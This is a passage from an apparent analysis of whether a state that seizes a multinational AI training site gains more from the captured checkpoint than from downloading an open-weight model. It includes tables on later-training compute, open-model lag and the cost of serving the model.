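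By late 2025, the share of compute used for later training had grown. Ettinger and colleagues used about 43,000 GPU-days to take their 32-billion-weight base model through pretraining, mid-training and training on long documents. They then spent about nine days on later training with a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took 11% as many GPU-days as the base model. If the whole cluster was busy during the nine days, all the later training together took about a third as many GPU-days as the base model.

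Later training takes a much larger share of the computing for Cursor's coding models. Digital Applied reports that later training of Composer 1.5 took more computing than the pretraining of its base model. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, Cursor's launch graphic attributes about 85% of the total computing to Cursor's own additional training, which would be almost six times the original pretraining. Some of that additional training was further pretraining on code. Cursor also has an unusual reason to devote so much computing to later training, since someone else paid for the base model.

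Leading developers of general models rarely publish such figures, and theory doesn't settle the question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits curves to results from small models and concludes that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, the share rises and then falls, while pretraining always gets the most. A tenth and an equal amount are therefore reasonable cases to work through, but neither is a firm limit.

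The same number of operations also takes longer in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning runs at half the speed of pretraining. Later training usually mixes reinforcement learning with ordinary training, so the table covers both speeds.

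| Operations in later training, compared with pretraining | Speed of later training | Days from scratch | Days from the halfway checkpoint | Ratio, halfway checkpoint | Ratio, fully pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Same as pretraining | 115 | 62 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| A tenth | Half | 125 | 73 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| As many | Same as pretraining | 208 | 156 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| As many | Half | 312 | 260 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

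All figures are for one example site. The halfway checkpoint saves 52 days in every row, which is nearly half of the total in the first row but only a sixth in the last. If later training takes as much work as pretraining, even a state that seizes the fully pretrained weights still has at least half of the work to do.

This gives the partners another way to protect themselves. They could do all the later training at a site in a country they trust and send none of the improved weights back to the pretraining sites. The host of that site could then seize the complete model, so the partners would be concentrating the risk in one place.

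### Downloading an open model instead

Anyone can download a model that is only a few months behind the best ones, so a captured checkpoint is valuable only if it leads to a better model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the best proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the day its weights came out.

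Other measurements give longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
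| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are not public | 8 to 10 months |

The last of these found a lag of only four to six months on public tests, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A state that wants a model for cyber operations, or for other unfamiliar problems, should therefore expect an open model to be further behind than the headline figure suggests.

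In the example run itself, the checkpoint would probably lose to the download from the start. Kimi K3, an earlier open model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and was close to the frontier when it came out in July. The choice is harder if the project is training a frontier model. Suppose that the finished model would match the best public model on the day of the seizure. Open models would then reach that level after the usual lag, and the state benefits only if it gets there first:

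4 × T × (1 − f) + P < lag

Here T is the number of days the whole project needs for pretraining, f is the share already done at the seizure, and P is the time later training takes on one site. The factor of 4 appears because one site has a quarter of the machines. The next table shows how far pretraining must have progressed for the captured checkpoint to win, if later training runs at full speed.

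| Length of the project's pretraining | Later training compared with pretraining | Lag of 93 days | Lag of 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days, as in the example | A tenth | 21% | Any point |
| 26 days, as in the example | As much | Never | 8% |
| 100 days | A tenth | 87% | 60% |
| 100 days | As much | Never | Never |

"Any point" means that the state could start from random weights and still finish before open models caught up. "Never" means that later training alone would take longer than the lag. The longer runs are more typical of the frontier, so a checkpoint from early or halfway through such a run is usually worth less than an open model the state could download for free.

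Two things could change this result in the state's favour. The lag starts on the day a proprietary model becomes public, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier. If the project were six months ahead of everything on the market, the state would have six more months. A state with half the machines would also need only half the time.

The frontier also advances while the state finishes the model. Since January 2026, open models have trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That lag corresponds to four months, so the frontier advances by roughly 2 points a month. A state that needs 62 to 73 days ends up 4 or 5 points behind the frontier, which is still better than a typical open model. A state that needs 156 to 260 days ends up 10 to 17 points behind.

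A state can also build on an open model, which makes open models a stronger alternative to the checkpoint. Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, even though Cursor built it on someone else's weights. Adapting a model can also take very little compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for all the retained stages of further pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning of a model for Indian languages, excluding failed runs and tests. The example site provides that many accelerator-hours every five and a half hours.

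A state that seized only the machines could therefore begin later training on an open model at once. With the halfway checkpoint, it would first need 52 days of pretraining, or 13 with the shortcut. For a specialised use such as programming, it might do better to spend those days training the open model.

### A few copies or a public service

Running a few copies of the finished model takes far fewer machines than training it. The weights take up 0.8 TB, so ten accelerators with 80 GB each would barely hold them. Sixteen would leave room for the text the model is working on. A hundred copies for ministries, laboratories or intelligence agencies would need 1,600 accelerators, or 16% of the site. Storing each weight in 1 byte instead of 2 would roughly halve the number of accelerators needed, usually with little loss of quality.

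One copy of the model can serve many people at once, because the accelerators read the same weights whether they produce a token for one user or for 64. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests of a 284-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model on a single server with four older AMD accelerators. The server produced 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 a second for 64 users together. Total output was 15 times as high, but each of the 64 users received only about 21 tokens a second.

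A public service could need more computing than one site can supply. Suppose that ten million people use 20,000 tokens a day each. A forward pass takes two operations per weight, so the example model needs 8 × 10^11 operations per token, or 1.6 × 10^23 a day for all users. One site delivers 3.5 × 10^23 a day at training speed. If the accelerators reach only a quarter of that speed when they generate text, the service needs almost two sites, before allowing for busy hours. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less computing per token, while agents that work for hours would use many more tokens per person.

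A large service also needs software that a training site doesn't have. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system that runs image processing, prompt processing and text generation on separate groups of machines, and keeps intermediate results from earlier text for at least 72 hours to avoid recalculating them. The K2 Team trained small additions to its models that let them generate text up to 2.2 times as fast. Much of this software is public, but the state's engineers would have to adapt it to the captured model.

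Unlike training, serving costs money for as long as people use the model. Epoch AI argues that this burden may be temporary, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Until the price has fallen enough, accelerators used to serve the model can't be used for training. If the state used half of the site's accelerators to serve the public as soon as it had a rough version of the model, finishing pretraining on the other half would take 104 days instead of 52.
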